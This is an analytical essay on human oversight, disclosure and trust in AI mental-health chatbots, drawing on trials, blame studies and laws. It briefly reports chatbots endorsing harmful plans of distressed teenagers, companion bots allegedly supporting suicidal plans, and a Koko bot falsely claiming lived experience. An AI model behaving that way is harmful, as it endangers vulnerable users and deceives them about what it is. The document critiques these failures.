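The 80% in the example is unlikely to hold steady through a working day. At 30 seconds each, a reviewer who reads everything gets through 960 messages in eight hours, and on average about one of them is harmful. That makes it tempting to read faster, and employers may encourage this because they pay for the reviewer's time. A filter reduces the volume and helps with this problem too. About one in 23 of the flagged messages in the example is harmful, so the reviewer has more reason to expect a problem.

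People also tend to approve the output of a system that is usually right, which researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

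These percentages don't transfer to therapy, because reading a scan is a different skill from judging a message to a depressed patient. Errors in text may be easier for a therapist to see. The case for having clinicians check AI messages depends on their ability to catch the bad ones, but direct evidence on therapists is hard to find. The clinicians in Lamm's study compared the quality of AI and human replies, which is a different task from picking out a dangerous reply among hundreds of good ones.

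The kind of error matters too. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, researchers posed as troubled teenagers and proposed six bad ideas to each of ten therapy chatbots, which endorsed them in 19 of 60 cases. All ten opposed using cocaine, and nine opposed bringing a knife to school. But nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month, and three endorsed a girl's wish to join her AI friends in eternity, apparently without recognising that she might mean suicide.

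Those prompts made failure likely, so we can't apply the 32% to ordinary conversations. The failures do suggest the difficulty a reviewer would face. A filter can easily flag mentions of cocaine or knives, and even a tired reader is likely to notice them. But a warm reply telling a depressed girl to take all the time she needs contains no alarming words, and it may look harmless to a reviewer who hasn't seen the rest of the conversation.

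### The psychologist who changed nothing

Hlynsson and colleagues report that the psychologist in the Swedish trial changed none of the AI drafts, which could mean that the drafts were good. The task was narrow, with one written comment a week on a set exercise, and the researchers had excluded people at significant risk of suicide.

Human therapists rarely send bad messages in such courses either. *What therapists do during guidance in individually tailored internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy* analysed 1,055 messages from therapists to patients with depressive symptoms and found two cases of inadequate detail, two of an unsupportive tone, one of content left unaddressed, and no case of a therapist failing to manage a risk. The most common lapse was missed correspondence, with 23 cases. The Swedish trial could have produced at most about 790 AI drafts (88 people over nine weeks),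 and probably far fewer, since many people dropped out. If AI drafts had faults of detail, tone or content as often as those human messages, the psychologist would have seen at most about four, so finding none would not be strange.

The other reading is that the psychologist had slipped into simply approving the drafts. Most people who are allowed to edit several hundred texts by someone else will change a sentence here and there, if only to add a detail the patient mentioned. Making no changes at all suggests that the psychologist was checking only whether each draft was safe to send, or had stopped reading closely. The researchers also had a reason to prefer light editing, because heavy editing would have blurred the comparison between AI and human feedback.

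The published facts fit both readings. Even on the favourable reading, the trial was too small to show that errors are rare. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, if a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in 790 drafts, the true rate of bad drafts could still be as high as about one in 260, almost four times the rate in the invented example.

A better test would be to slip a few deliberately flawed drafts in among the real ones and count how many the reviewer stops. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real bags. A clinic could do the same at little cost, as long as a second person made sure the flawed drafts never reached a patient.

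Safeguards that never had to act raise a similar problem. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor the chatbot's exchanges and receive alerts about harmful content, but no alert came during the study. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* tested a chatbot in 48 sessions with simulated users. Clinical experts gave 44 of the sessions the top safety rating, but no simulated user openly mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so the crisis protocol never started. Neither study showed whether its safeguard would have worked.

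### Who gets the blame

A human reviewer is also someone who can be held responsible. Dominic Candido, a New Hampshire psychologist who was not involved in the Therabot project, told Valley News (2026) that a clinician has a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's best interests and that an app doesn't really have one. The Australian practitioners who feared liability for recommending a chatbot were worried that this responsibility would fall on them.

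Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, tested how the public assigns blame. Each of 298 participants read one version of a story in which a clinician refers a patient to a support service, and the patient harms herself a few hours after using it. In some versions the service is a chatbot, and the company's founder is also its head of AI. In others it is a helpline where a man answers, and the founder is also the lead trainer. The chatbot or the man is caring, follows a script, or is uncaring. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the outcome, deserved blame and could have foreseen it.

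Participants blamed the chatbot about as much as they blamed Ben at every level of empathy, but the two stories differed in how they blamed the people around the helper. Participants blamed an uncaring Ben far more than Alex or Carol, but they did not blame an uncaring chatbot significantly more or less than the founder or the clinician. Across all three parties, blame was higher in the chatbot story.

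The abstract describes a wider gap between Ben and his supervisor than the results support. It says participants also blamed Ben more at medium empathy, but the detailed comparisons show more blame only when he was uncaring. At medium empathy, they considered him more of a cause than Alex but did not blame him significantly more. Only about 50 people read each version, so the lack of a significant difference between the chatbot and Carol is also weak evidence that people see them as equally at fault.

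Participants thought that Ben could have foreseen the outcome better than the chatbot could, except when both were caring. Yet they did not blame the chatbot less than Ben. Some rejected the idea of blaming software at all. One wrote that BeBetter was a computer program and could not carry "ANY culpability". Another thought that Carol should have researched the chatbot before recommending it.

Nobody in the story reviewed the chatbot's messages, so the experiment didn't test how people would judge a clinician who had approved the harmful one. The blame would probably be heavier, since participants often explained their ratings by how directly someone had been involved. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for an automated system they barely control. A reviewer with 30 seconds per message and 960 messages a day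 would be in that position. The company could truthfully say that a licensed professional had approved the reply, though the professional could have done little to prevent the mistake.

### What the law requires

Several US states now require a person to be involved, though they differ on what that person must do. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for some other support, such as keeping notes of recorded sessions. They may not let AI conduct therapeutic communication with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The Swedish arrangement, in which an AI writes to patients and a psychologist checks every word, might be illegal in Illinois.

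Under Vermont's H.816, signed in June 2026, patients may get mental health advice written by an AI only after a licensed professional has checked it, according to Valley News. Supervising replies after the chatbot has sent them would not meet that standard. A conversational chatbot is impractical if each reply has to wait for a professional, so the law probably favours slow written exchanges, such as weekly feedback on homework. Daisy Berbeco, the state representative who introduced the bill, says it is not meant to regulate technology companies.

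It is also easier to require professionals to review messages than to check that they do. An inspector can see that a professional approved each message, but can't tell from the signature whether they read it for 30 seconds or two seconds.

New Hampshire has not passed a law on AI mental health tools. Howard Pearl, a Republican state senator, tried to treat them as unlicensed practice, partly to get around a federal executive order that discourages states from regulating AI directly. Stakeholders could not agree, and the bill went to a study committee. Pearl, who is a farmer, compared AI to the tractor, which replaced the horse but still had a farmer driving it.

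Other states regulate chatbots that make no claim to offer therapy. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. Operators must also have a protocol that refers users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The law doesn't require anyone to read the conversations, though such chatbots may need human review most. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites research in which companion chatbots, used outside any clinical setting, often failed to recognise or properly address signs of a mental health crisis.

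The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the committee stressed monitoring after release, definitions of adverse events that suit AI, and ways to bring in a person during a crisis. Advisory committees do not make rules, and Valley News found that, as of August 2026, no federal agency had settled who oversees these tools.

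Therabot's developers seem to have become less hopeful about regulatory clearance. In 2025 they were aiming for it, which would have let them market the chatbot directly to people without access to therapy. In 2026 Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, told Valley News that he doubted Therabot would ever win FDA approval, because the agency is used to products that stay the same and the chatbot keeps changing. These changes also make oversight harder, since reviewers who have learned one version's typical mistakes may not recognise those of the next.

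The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Unusually, it also treats these people as a possible point of failure and requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. The Act separately requires providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

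An amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already need outside certification, including many medical devices. A chatbot sold for general wellbeing may fall outside the high-risk category, so how its maker describes it could determine whether anyone has to supervise it.

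The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has guidance on digital mental health technologies that covers safety and adverse event reporting. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it needs adapting for AI systems that talk to patients on their own. They also find that recent guidance from the UK government and the World Health Organization agrees on some minimum expectations. A chatbot should detect signs of crisis such as suicidal thoughts or psychosis, match its response to the level of risk, avoid encouraging dependence, and pass people at high risk to a human or an emergency service. Under those expectations, human overseers might see only the conversations that the software passes on, as in the filter example, and would then miss any crisis it fails to detect.

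## Disclosure, and when trust in automated care is warranted

Some laws now require providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but providers still have a reason to make the disclosure easy to miss. In many of the label experiments, people found the same words less supportive when they believed a machine had written them, so a provider could raise its ratings in the short run by hiding the source or leaving it vague. There is little evidence for the usual warning that patients will find out and lose more trust than the secrecy gained, though it may be right.

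### What hiding the source gains, and what discovery costs

Koko is a peer-support service where people post problems and strangers reply. In *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*, Morris, Kouddous and colleagues (2018) measured how labeling a reply as automated affected Koko users' ratings of it. In January 2018, 1,284 new users received replies that other users had written. For about a third of them, the app introduced the first reply as its own and called itself "just a robot". Of these users, 51.6% rated the reply "good", compared with 60.6% of those who knew a peer had written it.

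These people had come to Koko for help, so they were more like patients than the paid raters in most label experiments are. But the robot's introduction was apologetic, while the other group was told only that someone had replied. The apology may explain some of the nine-point gap.

The counselling experiment in Hong Kong is one of the few to have measured how people respond when they discover the deception. Learning the truth removed about two thirds of the gain from lying, but the deceived group still rated the chatbot's support slightly higher than those who had known from the start that they were talking to a chatbot.

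Survey respondents judge a therapist's hidden use of AI far more harshly than that. A patient who learns the truth after a year of confiding in someone also has more reason to feel betrayed than a participant who learns it after one 50-minute session. Until someone studies the longer case, the argument for honesty can't rest on the claim that hiding AI involvement always backfires. An argument based only on that claim would also permit any lie a provider was sure of getting away with.

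### Koko's test of AI-written messages

People often cite a later Koko test as proof that disclosing AI involvement undermines the support. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* has the fullest account, although the model was GPT-3, not ChatGPT. In October 2022, Koko let users who answered other people's posts ask the model for a draft, which they could edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people received support this way.

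Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, described the test on Twitter in January 2023. Users had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and response times had halved, to well under a minute. Morris added that the approach "didn't work" after people found out that a machine had helped write the messages.

Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users and that the benefit vanished when they found out. Morris told Gizmodo that "people" had meant Morris and the Koko team, not users. Morris said users already knew because Koko explained the bot when they signed up and each message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". The company stopped after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile".

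*Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy* still repeats the first version, that users stopped rating the messages highly once they learned how Koko had made them. It also says that Koko offered AI help on 30,000 posts and that helpers accepted about half the time, whereas Gizmodo reports 30,000 AI-assisted messages. All these numbers come from Morris, so the test is weak evidence.

If the correction is right, the test supports the opposite conclusion, because users preferred messages that openly carried the AI's name. That would fit a study described in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed*, in which recipients rated messages that peer supporters wrote with a chatbot's help as 20% more empathetic than messages people wrote alone.

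Even so, users learned little from Koko's note. Messages carried the same label, "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", whether the helper had rewritten the whole draft or pressed "send" after five seconds. Morris and colleagues had suggested four years earlier that the effort behind a supportive reply may matter as much as its content, but recipients of the AI-assisted messages had no way of judging that effort.

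Knowing that a bot helps with the messages is also different from agreeing to be part of a test, and no ethics board reviewed Koko's test. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that people seeking such support are vulnerable and that anyone trying unproven technology on them should "overly disclose". The medical ethicist Art Caplan, quoted in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, called the test a way to "set back the use of AI in mental health". After the criticism, Koko said in a statement, *Can harnessing AI help improve well being*, that its clinical advisory board would discuss guidelines for future work, including ethics review.

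### Why patients should know

One argument for disclosure is that patients have not really consented to treatment if they are wrong about something that would have changed their decision. The argument depends on whether knowing that an AI provides the therapy would have changed the decision, and for many people it might. About half the participants in the Swedish trial said they would prefer feedback from a human, even though they had answered advertisements mentioning AI.

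Only about 20% later asked who had written to them. The treatment was over by then and the answer could no longer affect any choice, so this figure is a poor guide to what people should be told beforehand, though it could mean that the source matters less than people think.

Disclosure also matters to people who would prefer an AI. Someone may choose a chatbot because no person will read the conversation. If the service doesn't disclose that moderators read flagged messages, it misleads that user as much as a service that hides its use of AI misleads someone who wants a human therapist.

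The argument from autonomy is that patients should decide whom they confide in, even if a human and an AI would help them equally well. Few therapists explain which manual they are following or which sentences they have used with other clients, but patients expect them to draw on training and habit. Most patients still assume that a message signed by a therapist was written by one, so leaving out AI help can mislead them. It may mislead fewer of them as more people come to expect AI help with writing.

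A third reason is that patients who know the source can judge the advice better. They can allow for language models' tendency to agree with them and to state falsehoods confidently. The evidence only partly supports this argument, since a label warns people to check the advice without showing which parts to check. People gave lower ratings to Koko replies presented as a robot's, although humans had written all of them, and readers in another experiment found the same medical advice less reliable when it was labeled as AI. They discounted everything by a similar amount, whereas good judgment would mean discounting bad advice more.

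### Softer forms of disclosure

Some providers rely on a general agreement at sign-up. Koko's early users accepted terms that allowed research on their usage data in aggregate. In 2016, under those terms, a bot answered users by finding a similar old post and presenting a stranger's reply to it as the bot's own idea. Users rated 79% of these replies "ok" or "good", but a few contained claims that no software could truthfully make, such as having struggled with an eating disorder. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the bot should not have reused such accounts. It is hard to believe that users agreed to this by accepting those terms.

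Participants in the Swedish trial gave much more specific consent, explicitly acknowledging that the researchers might mislead them. An ethics authority had approved the plan, and the researchers offered to tell everyone the truth at the end. Hlynsson and colleagues also had a scientific reason to mislead participants, because they could not otherwise separate the effect of the source from the effect of belief, whereas a clinic that hid its use of AI would gain only a better rating.

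Advance consent to deception could also make patients doubt a clinic's honest statements. In the trial, participants who were truthfully told that their feedback came from a human were still far from certain that it did. The trial can't show how much of this doubt came from the warning about deception, since every participant received it. But patients who know that their clinic sometimes lies about who is writing to them have good reason to doubt it when it truthfully says that a therapist is.

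### Two ways for trust to go wrong

Once patients know the source, they still have to decide how much to rely on it. Their trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for the task. Automation researchers call it disuse when people avoid a tool that would help them, and misuse when they rely on it for things it can't do.

The Swedish trial gives an idea of what people could lose through disuse. Anyone who turned down the course because an AI wrote the comments would have missed its large advantage over the waiting list. They would have lost much less if the provider had also offered the course without feedback, which worked about as well. Outside a trial, the alternative is often worse. According to KFF Health News, only 40% of people who get mental health care receive care that is "minimally acceptable".

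Misuse is most dangerous in a crisis. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes lawsuits alleging that companion chatbots encouraged users to cut themselves off from other people and in some cases supported suicidal plans. Most conversations are nothing like those alleged, but OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is roughly 1.3 million people a week, according to Valentina Neacșu's review *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026).

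People can't learn from ordinary use whether a chatbot is safe in a crisis; only deliberate testing can show that. Suppose a chatbot handles 99% of everyday messages well but only 60% of crisis messages, and one message in 1,000 is sent in a crisis. It then handles 98.96% of all messages well. Someone who sends 260 messages, the average in the Therabot trial, will probably never send one in a crisis, and will reasonably come to trust a chatbot that would mishandle four in ten crisis messages.

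### How a claim of oversight can do harm

When a service mentions human oversight, users may assume that someone would notice if they were in danger. A suicidal user who believes this may write to the chatbot and wait instead of phoning a friend or a crisis line. If a filter misses the message, or a moderator doesn't read it until the next morning, the claim of oversight has kept the user from help they would otherwise have sought.

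An example with invented numbers shows how effective oversight has to be. Suppose that 40 out of 100 users in a crisis would call for help if they knew that nobody was watching the chat, but only 25 would if they believed that clinicians were. To make up for the 15 who no longer call, staff must reach at least 15 of the 75 who don't call, or one in five. If they reach fewer, users would be safer with a chatbot that had no monitoring and told them so.

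Whether claiming to monitor users does more good than harm depends mainly on the share who stop calling for help as a result, which no study described here has measured. If the claim did not change what people did in a crisis, even weak monitoring would be a net gain. The claim might also encourage people to be more open about suicidal thoughts, giving reviewers more to act on, though people who fear judgment might write less.

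### An experiment with warnings

Researchers have tested the opposite kind of message, which tells users what a chatbot can't do. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked Chinese college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep, study pressure and finding help. The survey software randomly divided the 768 students in the analysis into four equal groups.

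One group read only this description. A second also read a privacy assurance that the chatbot would collect little personal information, protect it and explain how it was used. A third read the description and a warning that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, psychotherapy or crisis care, and that students should contact professionals or emergency services if their distress was severe or urgent. The last group read all three. The students then rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale.

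| Average score (1 to 5) | Neither message | Privacy only | Warning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Calibrated trust" | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.98 |
| Intention to use it safely | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| Risk of relying on it too much | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |

Averaged over the groups with and without the privacy message, the warning lowered the overreliance score and raised the intention to seek professional help by about half a point each, or roughly 0.7 standard deviations. It also slightly raised the students' willingness to use the chatbot as a supplement, although providers might fear that a warning would drive people away.

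The privacy assurance mainly affected how well protected the students felt, which rose by 0.91 standard deviations. It had little effect on overreliance or help-seeking. The students had no evidence that the promise was true, and the same words from a provider that sold their data would presumably have reassured them just as much.

Zhang and colleagues measured calibrated trust with five statements about having balanced confidence in the chatbot and knowing its limits. The chatbot didn't exist, so the study couldn't test whether students' trust matched its reliability. The warning also came close to supplying the answers, because students read that the chatbot could not replace professional care just before rating statements about that limit. The experiment is reasonable evidence that students understand a short notice, but not that a distressed student would remember it at night and call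 someone.

### What users say their trust rests on

When researchers vary competence directly, it seems to matter most for trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people ask a Google model about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. For half of them, the researchers varied how warm and how competent the model's answers were. Going from the least to the most competent version raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6.

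The other half used versions of the model that showed more or less of two kinds of empathy. Trust ratings rose by about half a point when the model showed that it understood the person's state of mind. Expressing shared feeling had no detectable effect on trust, though it made the model seem more human. This supports distinguishing cognitive trust, which is confidence in what the system says, from emotional trust, which is feeling safe with it and close to it. The participants had no psychiatric disorders, and many were asking about biology or history, so competence may matter less to someone who wants comfort.

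In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven Western countries who already used AI for emotional support. Perceived privacy was the strongest predictor of trust, with a standardised coefficient of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for personalisation and 0.15 for how human the system seemed. The measures of privacy and trust overlapped a good deal, so part of that link may come from asking nearly the same thing twice.

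Trust did not significantly predict how often people over 45 or people without a college degree used AI for support. They used it because they saw practical benefits. Tentative evidence suggests the same pattern among people who rated their social status as low. In these groups, a campaign to raise trust would probably not increase use, and a warning meant to lower trust might not reduce it.

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) had 24 frequent AI users keep diaries for two weeks and then interviewed them. Participants' trust grew from familiarity, some understanding of how the AI works, and feeling in control of the conversation. Most had fewer social and privacy worries with AI than with people, much like the users with severe social anxiety who valued a listener that doesn't judge. One participant wrote that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". The AI's positive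 and personal language seemed to make it harder for participants to remember they were talking to a machine.

Some of these grounds for trust are better than others.

| What the trust rests on | What it tells a user about safety |
|---|---|
| Answers that seem competent | Something about everyday questions, very little about a crisis |
| A sense of privacy | Nothing, unless the provider's data practices match |
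| No fear of judgment | Why it is easier to talk, but not whether the advice is sound |
| Familiarity | That past conversations went well |

Impressions and facts can differ most on privacy. A chatbot won't pass what a user says on to their friends, but Kadambi and colleagues point out that someone who confides in it is sharing the information with a company.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers would say that these studies don't measure trust. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting someone is more than relying on them, because people we trust can betray us, whereas things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Kant's neighbours could rely on his daily walk to set their clocks, but he would not have wronged them by staying in bed. On this view, trust involves counting on another person's goodwill or commitment. A program has neither, so patients can rely on it but cannot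 trust it. A high score on a trust questionnaire would then reflect either reliance or a mistaken belief about what the program is.

A common reply is that patients trust the people and institutions behind the machine. Someone who takes a pill relies on the chemistry and trusts the doctor who prescribed it, the company that made it and the regulator that approved it. Similarly, a patient in the Swedish course could trust the psychologist who read every draft, and could fairly feel let down by that psychologist if a harmful message got through.

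The reply works only if someone has made a commitment. A psychologist who checks messages has made one. The maker of a general chatbot may have deliberately avoided one, and Torous noted that ChatGPT told users not to use it for medical advice. People who confide in it anyway have little basis for trust beyond its reliability. They may not notice this because, as Neacșu argues, users bond with the chatbot and forget the companies and programmers behind it.

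The distinction between reliance and trust may not affect whether a patient gets better with a well-tested exercise, but it matters when something goes wrong, because a program can stop being reliable without anyone owing the user an explanation or a phone call. Reliance on an AI is therefore warranted for tasks where tests show that it works. Trust also requires people who have committed to act and are able to do so, and patients can judge that only if they know what those people do.

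### What an honest statement would say

Patients need to know who writes the messages, who reads them, when and how much they read, and what happens in an emergency. The term "human oversight" doesn't cover any of this. The answers below describe an imaginary chatbot with a filter like the weaker one in the earlier example.

| Question | A vague claim | An honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes? | "Created with clinicians" | An AI writes every reply. Clinicians helped to train it but do not write to you. |
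| Who reads? | "Professionals oversee our AI" | Moderators read the messages that our software flags. They can see your username. |
| When? | "Monitored around the clock" | The software checks at once. Staff read flagged messages on weekdays from nine to five, after you have had the reply. |
| How much? | "Human-reviewed" | Staff read about 2% of messages. In our last test, the software missed four harmful messages in ten. |
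| In an emergency? | "Support whenever you need it" | Nobody here will call you. If you are in danger, use the emergency number on this screen. |

The Swedish course could have given a much more reassuring account. An AI drafts the weekly comments, and a licensed psychologist reads each one before the patient does. Patients' homework answers go without names to a model that runs on a server in Sweden and does not keep the text. A complete account would also say that the psychologist had not yet changed any drafts.

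Even that course would need the line about emergencies. The researchers had screened out people at significant risk of suicide, yet 11 of those who answered the questionnaire on negative effects (9.8%) reported suicidal thoughts. A patient who mentions such thoughts in a homework exercise should know whether anyone will read it before the next weekly comment.

Users don't read long notices, and a provider could bury the important line in one. Zhang and colleagues recommend placing the privacy notice before users start to confide and repeating the warning whenever someone mentions self-harm or severe distress. Frank answers may also put off some people the chatbot would have helped, which is a reason to state what works as plainly as what doesn't.

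Providers could check whether users understand the disclosure statement by asking them a few factual questions, such as "If you wrote tonight that you wanted to die, would a person read it before morning?" The answers are either right or wrong, unlike users' ratings of how balanced their trust feels. If most users answer incorrectly, the provider has not disclosed its oversight, even if its terms of service describe it.
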